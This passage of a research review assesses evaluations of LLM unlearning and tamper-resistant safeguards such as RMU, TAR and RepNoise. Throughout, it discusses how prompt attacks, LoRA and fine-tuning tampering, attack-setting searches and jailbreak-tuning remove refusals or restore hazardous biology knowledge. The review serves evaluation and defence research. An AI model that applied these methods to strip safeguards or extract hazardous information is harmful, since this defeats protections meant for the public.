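Prompt attacks can also make unlearning look worse than it is. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared six unlearning methods on TOFU, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Three of the methods, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, had forget-quality scores between 0.919 and 0.999 for all three sizes of forget set, which means TOFU's statistical test found no significant difference between these models and a retrained reference.

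Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions about two authors the models were supposed to forget. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, including role-play and false claims of authority, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

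| Method | Forget quality | Attack success, average of eight styles (%) | Success of the "direct" style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| No unlearning | | 87.5 | |

Gupta and colleagues correctly conclude that a high forget-quality score doesn't show that information is hard to recover, but their success rates are weak evidence of how much the models remember.

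One problem is that the researchers did not calibrate the 0.2 threshold against human judgements. One of them checked ten replies, chosen to cover different methods and attacks, and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. The three disagreements suggest that moving the threshold wouldn't help much. In one reply from a SimNPO model, an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the reply scored 0.739. Two replies that gave the correct answer almost word for word scored 0.629 and 0.646, and another correct reply scored 0.190. Any threshold low enough to count all three correct replies as leaks would also count the wrong one.

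As further support, Gupta and colleagues report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and word overlap with the correct answers. But a wrong answer can also share many words with the correct one, as in Cho and colleagues' example of the invented dermatologist.

The larger problem is that they never attacked a retrained reference. Their main example of a successful attack is a SimNPO model outputting that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. A model never trained on data about him could guess that from his surname. In another supposed leak, a model correctly identified him as male.

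Some of the leaks are much harder to explain as guesses. An AltPO model generated the claim that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, and an NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. So at least some of the forget set was still in these models, but the 75% success rate also includes lucky guesses and mistakes by the judge. The result would be damning if a retrained reference scored 30% under the same attack, but a reference score of 70% would account for most of the 75%.

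It's also unclear how much the adversarial wording mattered. The "direct" style just asks the question and requests a full factual answer, yet it worked more often than the average attack against NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. Gupta and colleagues don't report the same judge's scores for replies to the plain questions, so much of the contrast between high forget quality and poor results under attack could come from switching measures.

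Gupta and colleagues did ask the questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of replies counted as leaks. They scored these replies by word overlap, with a threshold of 0.3, instead of using the judge. If the models answered in the language of the question, even a correct reply would share few words with an English reference answer, which could explain why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored zero. Gupta and colleagues warn against treating the two sets of percentages as equivalent.

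eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) omits these qualifications. Its summary says the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". That figure is the share of the RMU model's replies that scored above 0.2, whether or not they contained the right fact.

### RMU comes last in one study and first in another

RMU was the easiest method to attack in that study but the hardest in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026). This paper tested five methods on WMDP with an optimised prompt attack and two conversational attacks. On the plain biology questions, Llama-3-8B scored 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO. The best attack raised the RMU score to only 28.1%, but the SimNPO score to 60.1%.

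This is a good demonstration that the plain score hides large differences. But Diamant and colleagues go too far when they describe RMU's result as "robust erasure". They argue that if any method can recover the information, the model had only suppressed it. That rule is reasonable if the attack itself doesn't supply the answer, but three failed prompt attacks, with no attempt at fine-tuning, can't show that the information is gone.

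Diamant and colleagues' second RMU model is the public one that Łucki and colleagues attacked. Diamant and colleagues got it to 36.4% with their version of the optimised prompt attack, while Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% with the original version and 62.4% with fine-tuning. The same kind of attack on the same weights gave results more than 17 points apart, so even when a paper names its attack, a reader can't tell how hard the researchers tried.

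RMU's resistance on Llama also came with severe damage to the model, whose MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless biology questions close to the hazardous topics, and on these the score fell from 100% to 26%, about the level of random guessing. A model that can no longer answer safe questions about microbiology will resist many attempts to get dangerous answers. On the Zephyr version, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about one point, but the score on the nearby questions still fell from 98% to 47%. No human biologist checked these questions, although a human expert did check the cybersecurity set.

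A simpler flaw is that their worst-case score leaves out questions asked without an attack. The Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO scored 45.6% without any attack and 41.4% under the strongest attack, so its reported worst case is better than its ordinary behaviour. Including the unattacked score in the maximum would fix this.

The two studies differ so much that their rankings of RMU don't really contradict each other. One used open-ended questions about invented authors, and the other used multiple-choice questions about biology. They also used different models, attacks and scoring rules. Neither ranking shows whether RMU is robust in general.

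### What hosted models have to withstand

If a company hosts its own model and claims only that customers can't get hazardous answers by typing questions, fine-tuning attacks are largely irrelevant, because customers never touch the weights. RMU's developers assumed this kind of deployment, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their tests go beyond it. For representation rerouting, the 28% under prompt attacks is more relevant to such a claim than the 66% after tampering. Fine-tuning attacks still matter if the claim is that knowledge was removed, because what the weights contain doesn't depend on who can reach them.

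Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful even for hosted models, because fine-tuning can give a margin against prompts that nobody has thought of yet, much as engineers design buildings for loads well beyond what they expect. The result on 64 of 65 models supports this, but the margin can be very large, and a company can't tell from the gap between 28% and 66% how much its customers could extract. Tampering success on WMDP also did little to predict how the models did on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, although ordinary scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64. In a smaller experiment with nine models, mostly trained to refuse harmful requests, there was no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

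Hosted models also face strong attacks that need no access to the weights. On the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM, a conversational attack called Crescendo raised the biology score from 26.6% to 54.1%. The optimised prompt attack, which uses the weights, reached 49.3%. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that asking the same question many times can bring out answers that a single attempt misses.

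Developers also change the weights themselves. They routinely compress models before deployment, as *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* notes, and Zhang and colleagues showed that compression can bring back unlearned text. Further training can also undo unlearning. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set samples restored the full biology score for every method that Łucki and colleagues tested, and developers might well use similar material in a routine update. Li and colleagues propose unlearning as the last step before serving the model. This works only if developers repeat the unlearning and the tests after every update, and it offers no protection if customers can fine-tune the model.

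## When the attacker is not tuned or stops too early

Two studies ran the same kind of prompt attack on one RMU model and got very different results. Fine-tuning attacks have even more settings, and choosing them poorly can make a weak safeguard look strong. The attacker has to choose the training data, the software, the number of steps and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

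### Running the same attack again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise (representation noising), by changing small details of the original fine-tuning attacks. TAR rehearses such attacks during its own training. RepNoise's developers had reported that a Llama-2-7B model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues attacked the models published by the two teams and consulted both about the re-tests.

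| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (WMDP biology) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, worst of five runs | As harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates | Over 60% in all three attacks; TAR's developers had reported about 25%, 25% and 45% |
| Training software | As harmful as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more reliably |
| Learning-rate schedule | Not tested | Attack recovered most of the score consistently |
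| Prompt template | Not tested | First release scored over 45% before any attack, up from about 24% |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Retain-set text largely restored the score |

The random seed sets the order of the training examples. RepNoise's original code didn't shuffle them, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the published results for both defences fell within the range of the new ones. The original teams had reported correct numbers but missed how much they could vary. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best model. If one run in five succeeds, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.8^5$).

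The original attack on RepNoise also had a bug. It trained the model to predict the whole text, including the filler that pads short examples to equal length, instead of only the harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues fixed this and used a standard training library, RepNoise gave no visible protection. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and the attack, but separating the datasets did not change the outcome. RepNoise's developers had acknowledged that high learning rates defeat it, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even small changes in the learning rate can make it collapse.

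Qi and colleagues investigated why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were very large in the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights broke the model before it could relearn anything. Warming up the learning rate and then gradually lowering it prevented the jumps with practically the same amount of compute. So at least part of TAR's resistance depended on unstable training by the attacker. This instability shows up as a spike in the training loss, which an experienced engineer would probably notice and fix.

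The prompt-template figure of over 45% needs some care because it reflects two changes. Qi and colleagues put the question in Llama's usual chat format, and they had GPT-4o or a person read the answer from the full reply instead of comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D. But even adding only the marker that normally opens a text raised the first TAR model's score from 24.0% to 39.8%, while the undefended model's score rose from 71.1% to 73.2%. Much of the knowledge was therefore available without fine-tuning to anyone who formatted the prompt differently.

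The results with harmless training data are the most relevant to claims of removal, since training on text without the forgotten material shouldn't bring it back. For TAR, this argument holds only if the retain set contained nothing that helps with the WMDP questions. Without a retrained reference, Qi and colleagues can't rule out that the model learned some of the biology from the retain set. The retain-set attack also used about 2.8 times as much computation as the comparable forget-set attack, although they describe the extra computation for their new attacks as not noticeable.

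They also criticise TAR's developers for averaging the results of their original 28 attacks. Twenty of these fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights, and those two largely broke the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and the two LoRA attacks raise it to 65%. The average is just under 28%, which looks like near-perfect protection, but an attacker would use LoRA and reach 65%.

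TAR also damaged the model in ways that the original tests missed. With the second TAR release, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often produced nonsense when asked basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" Although TAR was a safeguard for biology, it weakened the model's ordinary refusals of other harmful requests, and compliance on one benchmark rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

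### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, accepted much of this criticism. They traced the prompt-template problem to biology material mistakenly included in their retain data, and trained new models without it. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new biology model stayed near 25% with every template, though it was also much worse at answering harmless biology questions.

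Tamirisa and colleagues also found a software fault behind the seed problem. The program that supplied the training examples had replaced their chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed this, attacks of 1,000 steps gave variable results, as Qi and colleagues had found, but the defence held for about 500 steps in all five repeats of one attack.

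They then set the default attack length to 500 steps, ran each attack with three seeds, and changed "thousands of steps" in the abstract to "hundreds". The average biology score after an attack rose from 31.3% in the first version to 35.2% in the revised one.

The new claim is much better supported. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results don't contradict it, and TAR survived nearly all of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, which lasted at most 50 steps. But the revised paper still averages over the three seeds, which can hide a successful run, and it still reports that some LoRA attacks succeed. The claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps" therefore holds for many attacks of that length, but not all.

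The revised paper also gives evidence that rehearsal can fix a known weakness. Attackers who trained an earlier version of TAR first on harmless text and then on biology brought its score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the rehearsals, 500-step versions reached only 29.7%. The fix works only if the developer thinks of the attack before releasing the weights.

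*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the attacks rehearsed in training to 300 steps. It also tests attackers who change the learning rate, the training objective or the order of harmless and harmful examples, which is closer to the evaluation Qi and colleagues asked for. Progress has been slow, though. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) still counted RepNoise and TAR as the only published methods with public models that gave "some" resistance. It added that harmful fine-tuning had defeated newer methods in the papers that introduced them.

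### Up to 360 attempts on each model

Qi and colleagues chose their changes by hand, but Hossain and colleagues automated the search in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data, and changes to the model's internal activations. A search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack, so each model faced up to 360 attempts.

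From each search, Hossain and colleagues kept the attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. They counted an attempt only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, the search can pick models that comply with harmful requests but have lost much of their general ability. When they removed the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% after full fine-tuning.

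Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of jailbreak prompts, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

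Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR helped the most, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting point, so it doesn't count damage that the defence did earlier. For TAR, the limit is also only about ten questions on the 560-question test, so which attempts qualify is partly down to chance. *TamperBench* measures refusals, and TAR's developers had reported from the start that their method worked less well for refusals than for hazardous knowledge. The result is good evidence against using TAR to protect refusals, but it doesn't test the revised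 claim about biology.

### Tuning the defence as well

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet attackers still got average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

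This comparison favours the attacker because the attacks had 40 tries to find good settings for each model, while the defences used default settings from their original papers, sometimes on models their developers had never tried. A defence can look weak because it was not tuned, just as it can look strong because the attack was not tuned.

Hossain and colleagues corrected part of this imbalance in a further experiment. They limited the attacker to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the training data, and found the strongest attack within those limits. They then searched for the settings of TAR and Booster that best resisted that attack. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the model for learning from it. Finally, they searched again for the best attack settings against the tuned defences.

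Tuning the defence helped a good deal against the weak attacker. On Qwen3-8B, it cut Booster's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The drops were smaller elsewhere, from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on the base version of Llama-3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also damaged general ability less than the default one did.

Against a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher. But Hossain and colleagues had tuned the defences only against the weak attack, so a version tuned against the strong one might do better. The experiment also covered only two of the seven methods. The results show that no tested defence withstood a strong attack, but they don't establish that these methods can't be made to.

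### Four ways to plan for an attacker

Even a defence with good settings may face an attacker who trains for longer than its developer expected. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences and argued that each protects a model only against a limited version of the attacker. They sorted the defences into four templates by what the developer trains for.

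| Template | What the developer trains for | What the protection assumes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable region | Refusals that survive small changes to the model | The attacker stays close to the released weights | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text that resemble noise | Training can't rebuild useful activations | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | A safe or useless model after a rehearsed attack | The real attack resembles the rehearsal | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
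| Coupling | General ability that falls as harmful ability rises | The attacker can't separate the two | SEAM, SDD |

The first template shows the reasoning most clearly. The developer minimises

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_{\text{align}}$ is its error on refusals and ordinary tasks, and $L_c$ is its error on ordinary tasks alone, weighted by $\lambda$. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the developer prepares for, and the maximum picks the most damaging of them. Every step of fine-tuning moves the weights a little further, and with enough steps they can leave $\Delta$, where nothing in the formula keeps the error low.

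This explains why a defence might fail, but doesn't prove that it must. Training against small changes can protect against somewhat larger ones. TAR trained against attacks of only 64 steps and held for about 500. The paper's sorting of defences into templates is also rather loose. AntiDote, which trains against generated LoRA attacks, appears under the first template in the table and under the third in the text. Only experiments can show whether and when a particular defence stops working.

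### Reading harm and ability together

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs. They fine-tuned every model with LoRA on the same 9,000 harmful examples. At eight examples per step, one pass through the data took 1,125 steps, and each run made three passes, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run, and they trained and measured undefended models in the same way.

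Plotting these measurements against the amount of training gives two curves for each model, one for harm and one for ability. If the defended model becomes harmful later than the undefended one, the horizontal gap between their harm curves is the extra training the attacker needed. If it is still less harmful at the end, the vertical gap is the protection that lasted through the test. The ability curve shows how much ability the model lost during the attack. If harm rises while ability holds steady, the attack worked, but if ability collapses as harm rises, the attacker may be left with a model that agrees to help but can't do much. A flat harm curve is evidence that the defence worked only if the defended model had reasonable ability at the start.

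Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and a rise of 0.022 would be a very good result for a defence, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. After three passes on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model at 0.528.

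Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defences delay harmful fine-tuning instead of preventing it. Their curves suggest that the delay was often small. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the attacker didn't need unusually long training to make progress.

In some runs, the attacker's model lost more of its ability. CTRAP trains a model to become useless if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. On Zephyr-7B, the model's harmfulness still rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, while its ability score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. VAA gives extra protection to the refusals that are easiest to undo. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, ability fell further, from 0.455 to 0.255, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241.

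The clearest exception to the general pattern was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate, so the developer would have to release a much worse model to get this protection. Each run also used only one random seed, and given Qi and colleagues' results, the outcome may not be the same in every repeat.

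The attack was far from the strongest possible. Zloczower and colleagues kept its data and objective fixed to study the effect of longer training, and the second and third passes repeated the same examples. The attack brought undefended Llama-3.1 to only 0.528, while the tuned attacks in *TamperBench* brought the similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.88. The two studies used different test prompts, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a defence that survived this attack could still fail against a better one. Zloczower and colleagues also tested no defence based purely on information removal, and they adapted one method from biology unlearning to refusals, which it wasn't designed for.

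### What a delay is worth

A developer could make the more modest claim that the safeguard makes an attack take more effort. Tamirisa and colleagues write in their limitations section that tamper resistance increases the initial effort an attacker needs but "can eventually be circumvented". Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That helps a buyer who knows how quickly a guard will arrive, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can keep working without being interrupted.

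The delay can be large in relative terms and still add little computing time. In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, an attack overcame LLMU, an older unlearning method, in under 20 steps, so a method that resists for 500 steps lasts at least 25 times as long. Qi and colleagues estimate that a typical 1,000-step attack on TAR takes about $9 \times 10^{17}$ calculations. One modern data-centre chip, running at a realistic $4 \times 10^{14}$ calculations per second, would complete 20 steps in about 45 seconds and 500 steps in under 20 minutes. Repeating the 500-step attack 40 times to find good settings would take about 12 hours. The attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, which may be harder to get than the computing time.

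*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that attacks needing no training also defeated safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

Only one person has to do the work of removing a safeguard, because anyone can copy the modified model. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. Slowing attackers down may help more for hazardous biology than for refusals, since many hobbyists want a chatbot that never refuses and far fewer would collect virology papers to restore missing knowledge. But even then, one shared copy would give everyone else a model without the protection.

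Casper says that carefully selecting training data makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering. Even with a tenfold increase, most individuals could still afford the computing for a single attack. Safeguards would have to become many times more resistant before cost alone deterred a determined attacker, and computing keeps getting cheaper after the weights are public.

The modest claim is more valuable when nobody is trying to break the safeguard. People who fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals by accident. In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.26 for a version defended with CRL. CRL did almost nothing against malicious attacks, so an evaluation limited to those attacks would not have shown this benefit.

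A defence that only delays an attack can also protect a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers. The company can limit the number of training steps and screen the data, so in practice an attacker may be restricted to something like 64 steps with 2% harmful examples. Booster's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B is relevant in that setting if the company tunes the defence for its own model and enforces the limits. Once the weights are public, attackers can choose the number of steps and the data themselves.

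## Checking the tests against models whose knowledge is known

A successful attack on an unlearned model may reveal knowledge the model still has, or it may supply the answers through its prompt or extra training. Running the same attack on a model that never learned the material shows how much the attack contributes.

### Recovering facts a model never had

Feng and colleagues ran this check on TOFU. They produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its 200 invented authors, ten for each, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of those authors to recover. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions still rose significantly. Without this control, a researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have reported that the unlearning had failed.

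Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations, accidental patterns that make unseen answers easier to guess. Some of it could also come from practice with the question format or from the choice of questions. If they drew 500 of the 2,000 questions at random, about 94% of the authors ($1 - 0.75^{10}$) would have at least one question in the training set, so the model would often have been trained on something about the person in a test question. Each explanation calls for a different fix to the benchmark, but all of them make a rising TOFU score weak evidence of recovery.

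### Can a prompt contain the answers?

Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues raised an RMU model's biology score to 53.9% with an optimised string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Feng and colleagues estimated how much such a string could hold. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 15:

$$\underbrace{1300 \times 2 \times 0.55}_{\text{answers recovered}} \approx 1430 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{100 \times \log_2 32000}_{\text{room in the prompt}} \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

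They conclude that the string may already contain enough information to produce the right answers. Their estimate of the information required is slightly high, because the model would get some answers right by guessing. A prompt would need only 1,040 bits to supply 40% of the answers, and the model would reach 55% by guessing the rest.

The string has room for the answers, but it probably doesn't contain them. The search program that built it used fewer than ten questions, whose correct letters amount to less than 20 bits, and had no access to the answers to the other 1,260 or so. The program also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which has the biology knowledge, but only on the same few questions. It's hard to see how this could have put hundreds of other answers into the string. More likely, the string kept RMU's noise from starting, and the model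 answered from knowledge still in its weights.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it memorised the test. They then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on this model. When they gave the prompt to the ordinary Llama, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that prompts can inject knowledge.

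This time the search could have drawn answers from the overfitted model, which had trained on all of them. But the search used only seven questions, and a gain of 14 points means nearly 180 more correct answers. The prompt may instead have made a small model better at multiple-choice tests. Fitting another prompt on the ordinary Llama and trying both prompts on unrelated subjects would help separate the two explanations.

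The experiment shows that a prompt can raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning. Part of the 24-point rise in score in the attack on RMU may therefore come from better test-taking in general, so the size of the rise is a poor measure of how much knowledge survived unlearning.

### Picking a letter or writing an answer

The 53.9% also depends on how the model gives its answers. It comes from WMDP's usual scoring, which takes the most probable letter. When Feng and colleagues had the model write its answers freely, the attack reached only 26.3%. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap. They restored the original score when the model chose a letter, but not when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts:

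$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid \text{question})$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of an answer. The failure to recover was clearest in models unlearned with NPO.

An attack may thus restore the ability to pick the correct letter without making the knowledge usable in conversation. But interpreting the 26.3% requires the original model's score on free answers, because these are harder to guess than letters and the original model might also score lower when it has to write them.

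The format can even reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly, using the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. They counted an attempt as a success if the text was shorter than a set limit. They compared two unlearned Zephyr models with the original.

| What counts as a correct answer | RMU, compared with the original | NPO, compared with the original |
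|---|---|---|
| The right letter is the likeliest of the four | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The right letter is the likeliest of all possible next tokens | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| The model writes out the right answer | Fewer in biology and cybersecurity | Generally more |

An evaluator using only the second format would call NPO a success, while one using only the third would conclude that it had made the answers easier to extract.

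### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a fine-tuning attack that should not be able to teach the model the facts it is tested on. They make the model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, such as the years of different events, then fine-tune it on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out, so if the model can date Pac-Man after this fine-tuning, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

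Behind the design is a strict definition of removal. Suppose $Y$ is the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, nobody could tell from the weights which year was correct. This makes sense only for facts that people can't work out from general knowledge.

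Deeb and Roger tested RMU, GradDiff, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Each attack trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

| Facts | How the facts were kept independent | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Separate events | At least 88% for all three methods |
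| MMLU questions | Training and testing on different subject areas | At least 88% for all three |
| WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Filtering out similar questions, leaving 785 of 3,260 | At least 88% for all three |
| Random names and birth years | Random generation | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two |

The share recovered is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Dividing by the original's accuracy accounts for any general benefit from practising the format, but not for guessing. If the original scores 70% and the unlearned model 62%, the ratio is 89%, but it falls to 82% once the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores. Without that subtraction, a model that knew nothing would score 25% and appear to recover 36%. The correction lowers the results slightly but doesn't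 change their meaning.

The birthdays are the exception. They didn't exist during a model's original training, so it has to learn them by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger therefore had a proper control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. After the attack, its accuracy was at most 31.2%, and since this was the best result over several settings, luck may explain much of the gap above 25%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate under 35% is about what the control would get, so GradDiff and training on wrong answers may have removed most of the information.

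Deeb and Roger originally reported the opposite. The first version of their dataset gave some people two different birthdays by mistake, and the attack recovered the information. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and the result changed once they corrected this. They suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are easier to erase than facts learned in the original training. If so, benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from the original training, though the evidence comes from only one dataset.

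This is a good but incomplete answer to Feng and colleagues' concern about re-teaching. Only one dataset has a control for what the attack teaches, and on that dataset two of the three methods seemed to work. For the others, Deeb and Roger rely on careful selection to keep the facts independent, and Feng and colleagues' TOFU result shows that hidden patterns can remain despite such precautions. But those patterns would have to bring accuracy nearly back to its original level on three very different collections of facts. It is much more plausible that the models still knew the answers. The format problem remains, because every test after the attack was multiple choice.

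Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested free-form answers. They trained a Llama model to forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on questions asking for the names of other authors. The model began to produce the forgotten names again, and they counted only exact full names. The model could not have inferred "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" letter for letter from training on "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", so the name must have survived unlearning. Training on the same kind of sentence mattered most for recovery. The model recovered less when fine-tuned on other questions about the forgotten authors, even though those questions contained their names.

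They also repeated relearning tests from BLUR, in which Hu and colleagues had found more recovery from training text closer to the forgotten topic. The sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When every model trained for the same number of steps and the best score from each run was used, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did, even though the filler couldn't have taught the model those answers. These results also show that facts learned by fine-tuning aren't always easy to erase, since facts about TOFU's fictional authors came back but the birthdays did not.

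A result is harder to interpret when an attack recovers little or nothing. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that training a model unlearned with its method, JensUn, on part of the forget set recovered little of the rest. The knowledge may have been removed, or the attack may have been too weak. Deeb and Roger warn that their own test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. They tried a milder version by making a model hide some birthdays while still answering questions about others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% back to 83%, but they don't know whether the result carries over to hiding that arises naturally.

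The test has since become a way to compare defences. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses it on models that scored nearly the same before the attack, because gains are hard to compare when the starting points differ. The test works only for separate facts, and an ability such as writing computer code is hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Attacking the reference as well

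Where researchers can afford a retrained reference, they don't need independent facts, because they can attack both models in the same way and compare the gains. *OpenUnlearning* turns this comparison into a score:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retrained reference}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose training on the forget set raises the reference model's score from 0.20 to 0.50 and the unlearned model's from 0.15 to 0.75. The gains are 0.30 and 0.60, so $R = 0.30/0.60 = 0.5$, which means the unlearned model gained twice as much as it should have. A critic who looked only at its final score would have attributed the whole gain of 0.60 to failed unlearning.

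The cap at 1 hides cases where an unlearned model learns more slowly than the reference, which suggests that the method made the model harder to train on this material. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, found both slower and faster learning. After 50 training steps, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten handwritten digits than the reference did, but more of the forgotten type of face. Each figure came from one run and 128 images, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Slow relearning can be useful as a safeguard, but a model that had never seen the data wouldn't behave this way.

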